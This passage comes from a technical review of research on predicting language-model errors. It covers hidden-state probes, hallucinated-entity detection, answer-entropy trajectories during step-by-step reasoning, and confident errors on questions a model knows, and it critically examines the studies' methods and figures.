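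*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, against 0.64 for the word classifier. The probe's advantage was smaller for code, and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the word classifier did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81). For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, question length alone had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.73 against 0.68).

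Correctness also became harder to predict as a model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer each math problem five times at three levels of reasoning effort, and tried to predict whether its most common answer would be right.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
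| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Long reasoning lets a model work out things it couldn't compute while reading the prompt, so the prompt's hidden state should predict less about the result. The word classifier also did worse, which suggests that the remaining errors were harder to predict by any method. A small neural network replacing the linear probe reached 0.67 at medium effort and 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal may remain in a nonlinear form. However, the figures are averages over three datasets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems.

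As with P(IK), the hidden states contained more information about general difficulty than about the model's own chance of solving a problem. On a set of 4,000 competition problems, the correlation with a probe's predictions was 0.83 to 0.87 for difficulty for human students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for a model's own success rate.

For reasoning models, it may help to read hidden states shortly after reasoning begins. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and kept only the 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on these states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word classifier given the same text. Only 45 of the responses were wrong, so the probe's advantage is uncertain (interval 0.032 to 0.206). The study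 also reports that a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word classifier did.

### Invented names in long texts

A forecast made from the prompt gives one number for the whole response, which isn't much help with a long text that is mostly right. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* instead applies a probe to every token as the model writes. This warning comes only after the answer has begun, but it can still be used to stop the model or mark a doubtful name before the user relies on it.

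The probes needed labels for individual names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each of these in the models' texts and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names. The labels are therefore noisy, and obscure but real names may be more likely to be labeled as hallucinated.

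The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, with further tests on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. An entity's score was the highest score of any token in it. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The LoRA probe also adapts the model's earlier layers.

| | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
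| Long medical texts | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes had the clearest advantage in long texts, where high entropy often reflects a free choice of what to mention next. On short trivia answers, token entropy could be just as good. For the smaller Llama model, it reached 0.938 on TriviaQA, against 0.918 for the linear probe. The probes were not trained on the medical and mathematical texts, so their results on those texts also show some transfer.

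Even the LoRA probe caught only about 70% of the invented entities in long texts when it flagged 10% of the real ones. According to the study, this is insufficient for practical use. When the probe was used to decide whether to abstain on short factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The monitoring model only reads this text, so its hidden states contain no direct record of the writing model's uncertainty. The probe must be using something else, such as whether the claim fits what the monitoring model learned in training. Probes on larger models worked better, and text from larger models was harder to check, which fits this explanation.

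This may also help with low-entropy errors, because a monitor with different knowledge might find the false claim unfamiliar.

### Attention entropy

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, studied another kind of entropy, called attention entropy. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which set how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. A head's weights on those earlier tokens add up to 1, so their entropy can be calculated, and it is higher when the weights are spread more widely. Attention entropy measures this spread and does not directly measure the model's uncertainty about the answer.

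Aiersilan computed attention entropy at the last token of an answer for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the relevant facts, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 when measured in the first layer. On the three datasets without such a passage, the best of the three layers tested reached only 0.489 to 0.774.

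Aiersilan attributes the signal to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer works almost directly on individual tokens, before the model has combined them into much meaning, so the signal may mostly reflect whether words from the answer also appear in the passage. If so, it would miss an answer that copies the wrong name from the passage.

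The same study reports an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes, usually best in the middle or later layers, and at most 0.541 for methods based on repeated sampling. This is little evidence that probes are better, because the two approaches used different information. The dataset supplied one right and one wrong answer to each question, and the probe used the hidden state after the model had processed one of them. The sampling methods measured only how much the model's own answers varied. That variation is the same for both answers in a pair, so these methods could hardly do better than chance. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch.

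The perfect scores come from a set of 400 simple statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris, or that it is Berlin. They cover only 78 facts, so the same facts must have appeared in both the training and the test data, and a probe could score well by memorizing them.

### Whether probes learn the error or the dataset

Supplied answers are also a problem because the people or models that wrote them may have phrased the right and wrong ones differently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested this in *PARALLAX* with their own probe, which compares hidden states from several upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the dataset's answers but only 0.62 with answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself.

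They also report that comparing answer texts, without hidden states, reaches 0.98 on HaluEval. The comparison uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. Their formula would also give both answers in a pair the same score, so the software must have computed something else.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that semantic entropy probes performed near chance on five of six datasets. On datasets that pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the pairing itself causes this result, as it did in Aiersilan's tests. Their finding doesn't contradict the results of Kossen and colleagues, who tested answers the models had written themselves.

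A more serious disagreement concerns RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) concludes that every method it tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.43 and 0.57. But *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an average of 0.859 across the dataset's tasks for a probe on a model that reads the finished text. *PARALLAX*'s claim that nothing works on this dataset is doubtful, because the paper used only 500 responses and its own table lists one method at 0.78.

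*Grounding Probes* also shows how mixing tasks can inflate a result. Pooling all of RAGTruth's tasks raised the probe's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.894. Errors are more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe can score higher by recognising the task without getting better at finding errors within it.

### Transfer to new subjects and larger models

The clearest test of whether what a probe has learned applies beyond its dataset is to use it on a different subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one classifier for each of six subjects, and tested each on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others, so more than three-quarters of the advantage over chance (0.5) disappeared.

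Other probes transferred better. After training on RAGTruth, the probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, though the wording of HaluEval's answers may have helped. They did worse on dialogue and summaries. The entity probes did as well on medical texts as on the general texts they were trained for.

Variety in the training data probably explains part of the difference. The entity probes were trained on about 25,000 responses on many topics. Probes trained on long texts also worked well on short answers, but probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 AUROC behind on long texts. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that combines hidden states with token probabilities and entropies. For Llama3-8B, training it on several question sets together likewise worked better than training it on the target set alone.

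Model size matters less consistently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a simple probe on the last token of the answer in 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.634 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.874 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. On HaluBench, a mixture of question types, AUROC had no clear relation to size. The probes were applied to finished answers, so the results don't show how well larger models' errors can be predicted from the prompt. Outsiders can't test the leading commercial models this way because their developers don't release the hidden states.

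Each probe works only with the hidden states of the model it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe even if the training texts stay the same. Even a probe that ranks answers well on new questions may need a new threshold. Suppose a probe calibrated on questions where 40% of answers are wrong gives an answer to a new question a 50% risk of error. If only 10% of answers to the new questions are wrong and nothing else has changed, the true risk is about 14%. *Grounding Probes* therefore advises users to set their own threshold, and Tong and colleagues state that their score is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

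## Entropy during step-by-step reasoning

A probe that reads only the prompt becomes less accurate the longer a model reasons. Once the model starts writing its steps, a monitor can instead track the answer entropy, which can fall, stay level or rise as the model adds steps.

### Measuring answer entropy along a chain

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve each mathematics problem once at temperature 0.1. Software then split each solution into steps at the model's own markers, such as "Step 2:", and at line or sentence breaks elsewhere. For each step, the model was given the problem and the solution up to that point, and it generated five continuations of up to 150 tokens at temperature 0.7. The answer entropy at that step is the entropy over the five final answers.

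If five continuations from the first step end in 42, 42, 36, 40 and 18, the entropy of their answers is 1.332 nats. If three of the five answers are 42 and two are 36 after the second step, the entropy falls to 0.673. If all five are 42 after the third, it falls to zero. The measurement is coarse because five answers can produce only seven entropy values (0, 0.500, 0.673, 0.950, 1.055, 1.332 and 1.609).

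Zhao calls a chain monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. The paper describes this as entropy decreasing at every step, but the rule also accepts chains whose entropy stays level. If all five continuations agree at every step, the entropy is zero throughout and the chain counts as monotone, whether its answer is right or wrong.

Chance strongly affects which chains pass. Suppose the model's true answer distribution stays at 0.9 and 0.1 throughout. Five samples then give an estimated entropy of 0 with probability 0.59, 0.500 with probability 0.33 and 0.673 with probability 0.08. Across five measurement points, the estimated entropy rises at least once 82% of the time. A completely certain model never shows a rise. The rule therefore partly tests whether the model was nearly certain all along, and a chain with more measurement points is more likely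 to fail.

### Chains whose entropy never rises

On the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH-500 (500 competition problems), chains without a rise in entropy were right more often than chains with one. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the first three, show what would happen if a monitor treated any rise as a warning.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chains without a rise | 68.1% | 27.0% |
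| Accuracy without a rise | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| Accuracy with a rise | 81.7% | 30.4% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 56% | 84% |
| Right answers flagged | 29% | 56% |

The number of rises is more informative than whether any rise occurred. On GSM8K, accuracy was 93.2% with no rises, 86.4% with one and 72.3% with two. Among chains with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.017).

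Zhao concludes more broadly that the shape of the entropy curve predicts correctness, while the total drop from the first step to the last doesn't. The evidence on the total drop comes from a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, where its correlation with correctness was −0.059. In the same pilot, 68.8% of chains whose entropy never rose were right, against 46.8% of the others, a gap of 21.9 percentage points. Using only the first two transitions between steps recovered 16.7 of these points, about three-quarters of the gap, with 60% of the compute. The method would therefore be useful as an early warning, since a monitor could stop a doubtful chain after three steps.

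The pilot is a weak basis for either claim. The model solved 63.0% of the pilot's problems, but the full GSM8K figures imply an accuracy of 89.5%. A random sample of 300 problems can't differ that much from the full set by chance, so something else must have changed between the two runs. The gap also varied between seeds, at 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points in three further runs of the pilot.

Solving each problem three times and counting votes is simpler than measuring the entropy at every step, and it did as well with fewer tokens, using 831 per problem compared with about 1,500. When both methods answered the same 73.7% of the pilot problems, voting was right on 70.6% of them and the entropy rule on 68.8%. However, the entropy rule can give a warning partway through a single solution, while voting needs several complete ones.

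Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes less calibrated as a chain gets longer, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This rise probably has more to do with which problems need eight steps than with chain length itself. The formula that turned token probabilities into confidence gave every chain a value between 0.802 and 0.818 at the first step, so the ECE is roughly 0.81 minus the accuracy. Zhao notes that average confidence hardly changed at later steps, so an ECE of 0.312 would be expected if about half of the chains that reach an eighth step are right.

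### A preregistered reproduction

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan, then repeated the experiment with four models on both full test sets. The four models included the Qwen model from the original study and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason at length from the outputs of a larger reasoning model.

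The third column of the table is the accuracy of chains without a rise minus that of the others, in percentage points. The fourth is the correlation between the total drop in entropy and correctness. The last three are the AUROCs of the yes-or-no flag, the number of rises, and the entropy at the final step.

| | No rise | Gap | Total drop | Flag | Rises | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
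| Qwen, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.018 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.414 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.030 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.163 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.126 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.370 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.459 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
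| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.379 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

The main finding holds for the three ordinary instruction-tuned models. Chains without a rise in entropy were more accurate on both test sets, and for Qwen the gaps were close to the original 11.5 and 33.3 points. Chains with more rises were also less accurate in all eight combinations of model and test set, and the size of the largest rise again gave little information about accuracy. These results support the finding more strongly than an exact repetition would have, because Cochran used different software, a different temperature for the main chain and a different way of splitting it into steps.

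The flag can be a poor detector even when the accuracy gap is large. On MATH-500, 74% of Qwen's chains without a rise in entropy were right, compared with about 46% of the others. But only 73 of the 499 chains had no rise, so the flag separated only 54 of the 252 right answers from most of the errors. Its AUROC was 0.569.

The claim that the total drop in entropy is uninformative held for Qwen on GSM8K, the only setting where the original study measured it, and for Mistral on GSM8K. It failed in the other six combinations of model and dataset. Among the instruction-tuned models, it failed most clearly for Qwen on MATH-500.

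The difference probably comes from where the entropy starts. On an easy problem, the answer is usually right, but the continuations may agree from the first step, which makes the total drop zero. On a harder problem that the model fails, entropy might start at 1.609 nats and end at 1.332, a drop of 0.277. Ranking by total drop puts this failure above the easy success. If nearly every chain starts with scattered answers, as is likely on competition problems, the total drop depends mostly on the final entropy, which predicts correctness.

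Final-step entropy had a higher AUROC than the flag in all eight combinations. AUROC puts a yes-or-no flag at a disadvantage because the flag can't rank chains within either group, but final-step entropy also beat the number of rises in seven of the eight. Under the original study's measure, the area under a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered, it beat the flag in six or seven, depending on the range of the curve, which the original paper doesn't state. The model's entropy at the final step therefore seems to matter more than whether entropy rose along the way. Final-step entropy is less helpful for an early warning, though, because it is available only when the reasoning is nearly finished.

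Most of the benefit of using only the first two transitions disappeared. For Qwen, they recovered 50% of the full gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. Only Mistral on GSM8K exceeded the original 76%, with 85%, but its chains had a median of three measured points, so the first two transitions were often the whole chain. The gap is also smaller partly because the shorter test lets more chains pass. On MATH-500, 38.5% of Qwen's chains had no rise in entropy over the first two transitions, compared with 14.6% over the full chain.

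Only 17 of the DeepSeek model's 1,319 chains on GSM8K and 3 of its 500 on MATH-500 had no rise in entropy, so the flag marked almost none as reliable. With so few chains, the gaps of 48.9 and 10.0 points mean very little. The number of rises still predicted correctness, though less well than final-step entropy. Cochran doesn't generalise from this one model to other reasoning models. But entropy has more chances to rise in longer chains, so the flag could have the same problem with other models that write them.

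### How the test set-up affects the results

Several choices that look like technical details change what these numbers measure:

- **The token limit.** Cochran limited each main chain to 600 tokens, which cut off 36% of Qwen's chains on MATH-500. At the original study's limit of 512, the figure would have been 45%. The DeepSeek model solved only 34% of GSM8K, far below its real ability, because the limit stopped many chains before they reached an answer.
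- **The definition of a step.** The prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the software looked for blank lines. Mistral often followed the prompt literally, so the software read many of its solutions as a single step. It had to exclude 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems for having fewer than two usable points. The remaining chains had few points at which entropy could rise, which helps explain why so many passed.
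- **The maximum number of steps.** The software measured at most eight steps and merged everything after that into the last one. About half of Qwen's MATH-500 chains had at least eight.
- **The last usable point.** When a finished chain already contains its answer, the model often has nothing to add, so the continuations are empty and the final entropy comes from one step earlier. In a sample of 100 problems, this happened with 65 of 67 finished chains and none of the 33 that the limit had cut off. Final entropy therefore refers to a different point in the two groups.

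Unfinished chains don't explain the correlation between total drop and correctness on MATH-500. They could have produced it, because a chain cut off by the token limit still has high entropy, so its total drop is small. Hard problems have longer chains, which are more likely to be cut off, and are also the ones the model gets wrong. When Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, the share of unfinished chains fell to 3.2% and the correlation rose, with a 95% interval of 0.423 to 0.568.

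Cochran's definition of a right answer favours final-step entropy. It counted a problem as solved if the most common of the last five sampled answers was right, and computed final entropy from the same five answers. When those answers are scattered, one may be the most common only by chance. On 100 MATH-500 problems, grading the answer in Qwen's main chain instead lowered the AUROC of final entropy from 0.772 to 0.698. The AUROCs of the flag and the number of rises stayed at 0.541 and 0.660. Final entropy still had the highest AUROC, but its lead over the number of rises shrank from 0.112 to 0.038.

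The flag also varies a good deal from run to run. Qwen's two MATH-500 runs, one at each token limit, matched on whether a chain had a rise for 83.3% of the problems, but two unrelated flags would have matched for about 75%, because so few chains passed in either run.

Zhao used a tolerance of 0.01 nats and cites the identical results at any tolerance up to 0.10 as another sign of robustness. Cochran points out that arithmetic almost guarantees this. Even when some continuations give no readable answer, five or fewer answers can produce only 13 different entropies, and the smallest difference between any two is 0.0152 nats. A tolerance below that can't change anything, and only 1.9% of the observed rises were 0.10 nats or less. Changing the number of samples is a better test. In the original pilot, the gap stayed between 21 and 23 points with three, five or ten samples, but the share of chains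 without a rise fell from 84% to 70%, as expected if more samples reveal more rises.

### When falling entropy means progress

Entropy depends only on the model's own distribution, and it can fall because the model is settling on a wrong answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when a fall should count as progress. Let $H_k$ be the answer entropy after step $k$, and let $P_k$ be the total probability that the model then gives to valid answers. Their assumption is that

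$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} \;\middle|\; H_k < H_{k-1}\right] > 0$$

Among steps that lower the entropy, the log-probability of the valid answers must rise on average. The average covers many questions and reasoning chains, so individual steps can still go wrong.

The definition of entropy does not guarantee this, as a small example shows. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the right answer and one wrong answer, for an entropy of 0.693 nats. The next step is equally likely to raise the right answer's probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Entropy falls to 0.325 nats in both cases, so entropy alone would show the same apparent progress whether the right answer had become more or less likely. The average change in the logarithm of the right answer's probability is (ln 1.8 + ln 0.2)/2 = −0.511, so the assumption fails.

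In this example, the average probability of the right answer stays at 0.5. The average stays constant in any chain if the model draws its steps and its continuations from the same distribution, because the earlier probability is already an average over every way the chain could continue. So if steps that lower the entropy raise the probability of the right answer on average, other steps must lower it.

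Falling entropy can mean progress when the right answer is already the more likely of two. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8, and the next step raises that to 0.95 two times in three and lowers it to 0.5 otherwise. The entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.199 nats in the first case and rises to 0.693 in the second, so falling entropy always means progress in this example. If the wrong answer is the one that starts at 0.8, the entropies are the same, but each fall lowers the right answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.05. Falling entropy should therefore be a good sign on questions within a model's ability and a bad one on questions where the model already leans towards a mistake.

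The assumption is hard to meet because the logarithm gives more weight to changes at low probabilities. When the right answer's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its logarithm rises by 0.172, but when the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05, its logarithm falls by 1.386. In a mixture of these two kinds of question, the assumption holds only if the right answer starts at 0.8 in at least about 89% of them. Falling entropy could still be a useful signal at 80%, even though the assumption fails there.

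### Tests on sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that pretraining alone gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold. If the steps in a text help to predict the answer that follows, a model that imitates such texts well enough will also write steps that help to predict its own answer, but that answer may be wrong. Fine-tuning on worked solutions with correct answers makes the steps informative about the correct answer, and rewarding correct answers should strengthen this connection. They offer this as a reason to expect the assumption to hold after post-training, but do not prove that any training method makes it hold.

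Testing the assumption directly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers instead measured the correlation within each chain between answer entropy and $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. They had each of sixteen open-weight models write one chain per question and drew 16 continuations at regular points along it. A positive correlation means the right answer usually becomes more probable as entropy falls, and a negative one means it usually becomes less probable. The table shows the average for six models before and after instruction tuning, on GSM8K and on algebra problems from MATH.

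| | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |

Tuning raised the correlation in every pair shown, but the Qwen base models already had high correlations on GSM8K, so not all base models lack alignment. Correlations were lower on the harder MATH problems, as one would expect if the right answer is less often ahead at the start.

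To separate the effect of training from other differences between models, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma-2-2B base model on GSM8K's worked solutions and measured the correlation every 25 training steps. It rose from negative to positive. They also shuffled the tokens of each partial chain before drawing continuations, and the correlation for the Qwen2.5-3B base model fell from 0.682 to −0.132. The correlation therefore depends on the reasoning in the chain and not just its length.

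Unreadable answers may have distorted some of these values, because the software put every output without a recognisable answer into a single extra category. If a growing share of continuations are unfinished or in the wrong format, that category comes to contain most of the outputs, and both the entropy and the probability of the right answer fall. This looks like growing certainty in a wrong answer. Base models often ignore a required format, and fine-tuning Gemma on GSM8K also taught it to end with the answer in a fixed form, so part of the improvement could come from formatting.

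A distilled DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.795 on GSM8K but −0.775 on MATH, the lowest value in the study. The negative score would mean that the model's falling entropy usually accompanied a move away from the right answer, but it should be treated with particular caution because the study limited each output to 600 tokens. In Cochran's sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, the same limit cut off 58% of the chains from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

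### Better alignment with worse calibration

Post-training makes entropy a better guide to progress, even though it often makes confidence less accurate. Both can happen because alignment describes the direction in which an answer's probability moves within a chain, while calibration compares the level that probability reaches with accuracy over many questions.

For example, suppose every question has two possible answers, and each chain starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A base model ends each chain with a probability of 0.6 for one answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Measured only at the start and the end, the correlation is +1 in the 60% of chains that move towards the right answer and −1 in the rest, which averages to 0.2.

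After post-training, the model ends each chain with a probability of 0.99 for one answer, and that answer is right 85% of the time. More chains move toward the right answer, so the average correlation rises to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.14 because the final probability exceeds the accuracy. The remaining errors are harder to notice, since the final entropy is 0.056 nats whether the answer is right or wrong.

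### Where chains go wrong

Answer entropy shows when a model's eventual answer becomes uncertain, but not which step contains a mistake. To find the mistakes, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, split reasoning chains from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters into segments at blank lines. The model was solving problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME. Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, marked a segment invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the right answer. A failure onset is an invalid segment that follows a valid one.

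More than 85% of error onsets fell in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the chains contained exactly one invalid segment. The first percentage depends partly on how long the chain continues after the error, so there may be less time for a warning than it suggests. Wrong chains were much longer than right ones because the model kept building on its mistake. An error in segment 20 comes halfway through a chain of 40 segments but only a quarter of the way through a chain of 80. The finding is better evidence that models continue long after an error than that errors come unusually early.

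Zhu and colleagues also found that a segment's average token entropy rose sharply at the failure onset compared with nearby segments.

The entropy spike occurs in the same segment as the mistake, not in an earlier one. A monitor that waits for the segment's average therefore can't prevent the error, but it can stop the model from building on it. Entropy may still rise a few tokens before the false statement, but an average over the whole segment can't show whether the uncertain tokens came before the statement or were part of it.

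Spikes in token entropy also occur in correct reasoning. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ERR+* that correct chains had more frequent and larger drops in token entropy than wrong ones. Entropy must rise between drops, so correct chains must also have many rises. A rise may mark a point where the model has several plausible next steps, and what follows may matter more than the rise itself.

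For this comparison, Jiang and colleagues pooled attempts at all 30 problems of a 2024 competition before separating correct chains from incorrect ones, so the correct chains came mostly from the easier problems. The difference in entropy patterns could therefore reflect the problems' difficulty as well as the quality of the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues warn that a drop in entropy doesn't show that a step is correct. When they used drops as a training reward, they gave it only to chains with a correct final answer.

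Some failures can be avoided at the point where they begin. Zhu and colleagues returned to the last valid segment before an error and had the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, a warning at that point would have helped only if the system could abstain or get help from elsewhere, because no continuation succeeded.

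They used these findings to build a method called GUARD. At the start of each segment, it compares the entropy of the first token with all earlier values in the chain. If the entropy is above their 90th percentile, the model writes three short continuations, two of which begin with a prompt to reconsider, and keeps the one with the lowest average token entropy. On eight benchmarks, GUARD raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 51.3% to 59.8%.

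Most of that gain depended on a stopping rule that doesn't use entropy. Once a chain has used 80% of its token limit, GUARD ends the reasoning as soon as the model is about to write "Wait". Without this rule, average accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unmodified model. The entropy trigger may work better with the stopping rule, but by itself it prevented few errors.

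## When entropy and correctness come apart

GUARD and other entropy triggers can act only when the model's probabilities spread out. They miss some wrong answers because the probabilities barely spread, and they raise false alarms on some good answers where the spread is large.

### Two questions that look the same

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03 on each of two questions. The likelier answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. The entropy is 0.135 nats for both questions, and any other score calculated from the probabilities alone, such as the gap between the top two, is also the same for both. Drawing more samples doesn't help distinguish the two cases, since it only estimates the same probabilities more precisely.

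If 80% of the answers with this distribution are right, a confidence of 0.8 is still calibrated for the group. But it doesn't identify which 20% are wrong, and no confidence based only on the distribution can bring the group's average Brier score below 0.16.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, and so miss errors that the model repeats consistently. This is true of the cases above, but measuring consistency still helps detect errors on average, because answers tend to vary more when the model lacks the correct one.

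Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related result by imagining a question about the findings of Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study, which exists in one possible world but not in another. A model given only the question behaves identically in both worlds. An honest model would have to answer correctly with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ in the first world and abstain with at least that probability in the second. The two probabilities would add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon < 0.5$, so no model can do both.

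Mason and Anand recommend that companies release token entropies along with the text. This doesn't remove the obstacle, because the entropies would also be the same in both worlds. A system needs outside information, such as retrieved documents, to tell the worlds apart. In practice, entropy helps because a real study has usually left traces in the training text.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

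A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of Google searches) six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six responses matched the reference exactly. About 66% of questions from TriviaQA and 32% of those from Natural Questions met this criterion. Fewer than 6% of questions got both right and wrong responses.

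They then put the known questions into other prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The models now got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted for truthful and meticulously accurate answers.

Simhi and colleagues checked the classification by pushing the model's hidden states in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The two groups therefore differ, although most errors on known questions remained.

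They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that best separated them, with certain answers treated as right and uncertain ones as wrong. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain. The table shows the results for Mistral before and after instruction tuning.

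| Errors counted as certain | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, first-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% |
| Base, semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Tuned, first-token probability | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Tuned, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 31.2% |

"Certain" here means only that an answer falls on the confident side of the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Any imperfect detector leaves some errors on that side. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.8, that threshold would miss 28% of the errors, well within the range that Simhi and colleagues found.

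The recurrence of these errors is better evidence that they are a distinct group. On Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by 13% to 27%, with certainty measured by semantic entropy. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4% to 10%. High-certainty errors are therefore more likely than random ones to recur under another prompt, although most don't.

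The 9% to 43% is a share of the errors on known questions, meaning those the model answered correctly at least once. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, errors on known questions made up about 3% of all questions, and the subset it made with certainty made up about 0.6%. The model never correctly answered another 32% of questions, and the study doesn't count how many of those errors it made with certainty.

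Lowering the temperature should make more errors look certain if the threshold stays fixed. If a single token decides between two answers and one has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance that ten samples all give that answer from 11% to 55%. But samples also agree more often when the answer is right. Simhi and colleagues computed semantic entropy from samples at temperature 1, and report similar results at 0.5.

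They also compared ways of catching these errors. Methods based on sampling or entropy did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty errors, while a probe on hidden states did only slightly worse on them. Training the probe on a larger share of high-certainty errors improved it further. A second model might also help, because among questions whose answers both models had learned, only 9% to 16% of those missed by at least one were missed by both.

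### Citations and refusals

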